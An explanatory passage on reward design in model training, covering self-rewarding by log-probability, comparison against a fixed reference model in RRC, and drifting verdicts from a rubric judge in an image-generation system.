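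Self-rewarding training has no fixed check on the model's answers. In the version that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, an answer's reward is the log-probability that the current model gives it. The paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. These rewards make the model's most probable answers even more probable, which helps if those answers are usually right, but a wrong answer with high probability would also get a high reward in every round.

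A changing reward also makes progress harder to measure. Suppose an answer earns a point for each comparison answer it beats. If the comparison answers come from the current policy, an answer beats half of them on average, so the average reward doesn't rise as the policy improves. *RRC* (2026) instead draws the comparison answers from a fixed reference model. The reward for a given answer then doesn't depend on the current policy, and a higher average means better answers by that standard.

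The scoring can drift even when nobody retrains the judge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a system that generates pictures of people wearing a chosen garment, with a judge that marks each picture against a list of criteria. The judge marked 11 per cent of criteria as failed at the start, 3 per cent when the reward peaked around step 40, and 19 per cent at the end. The paper attributes this to the judge giving different verdicts on pictures of similar quality. The failure rate alone can't establish that, because worse pictures would raise it too. To check that their results did not depend on the judge's model family, the researchers also scored the finished models with a judge from a different family, which ranked the three reward designs in the same order.
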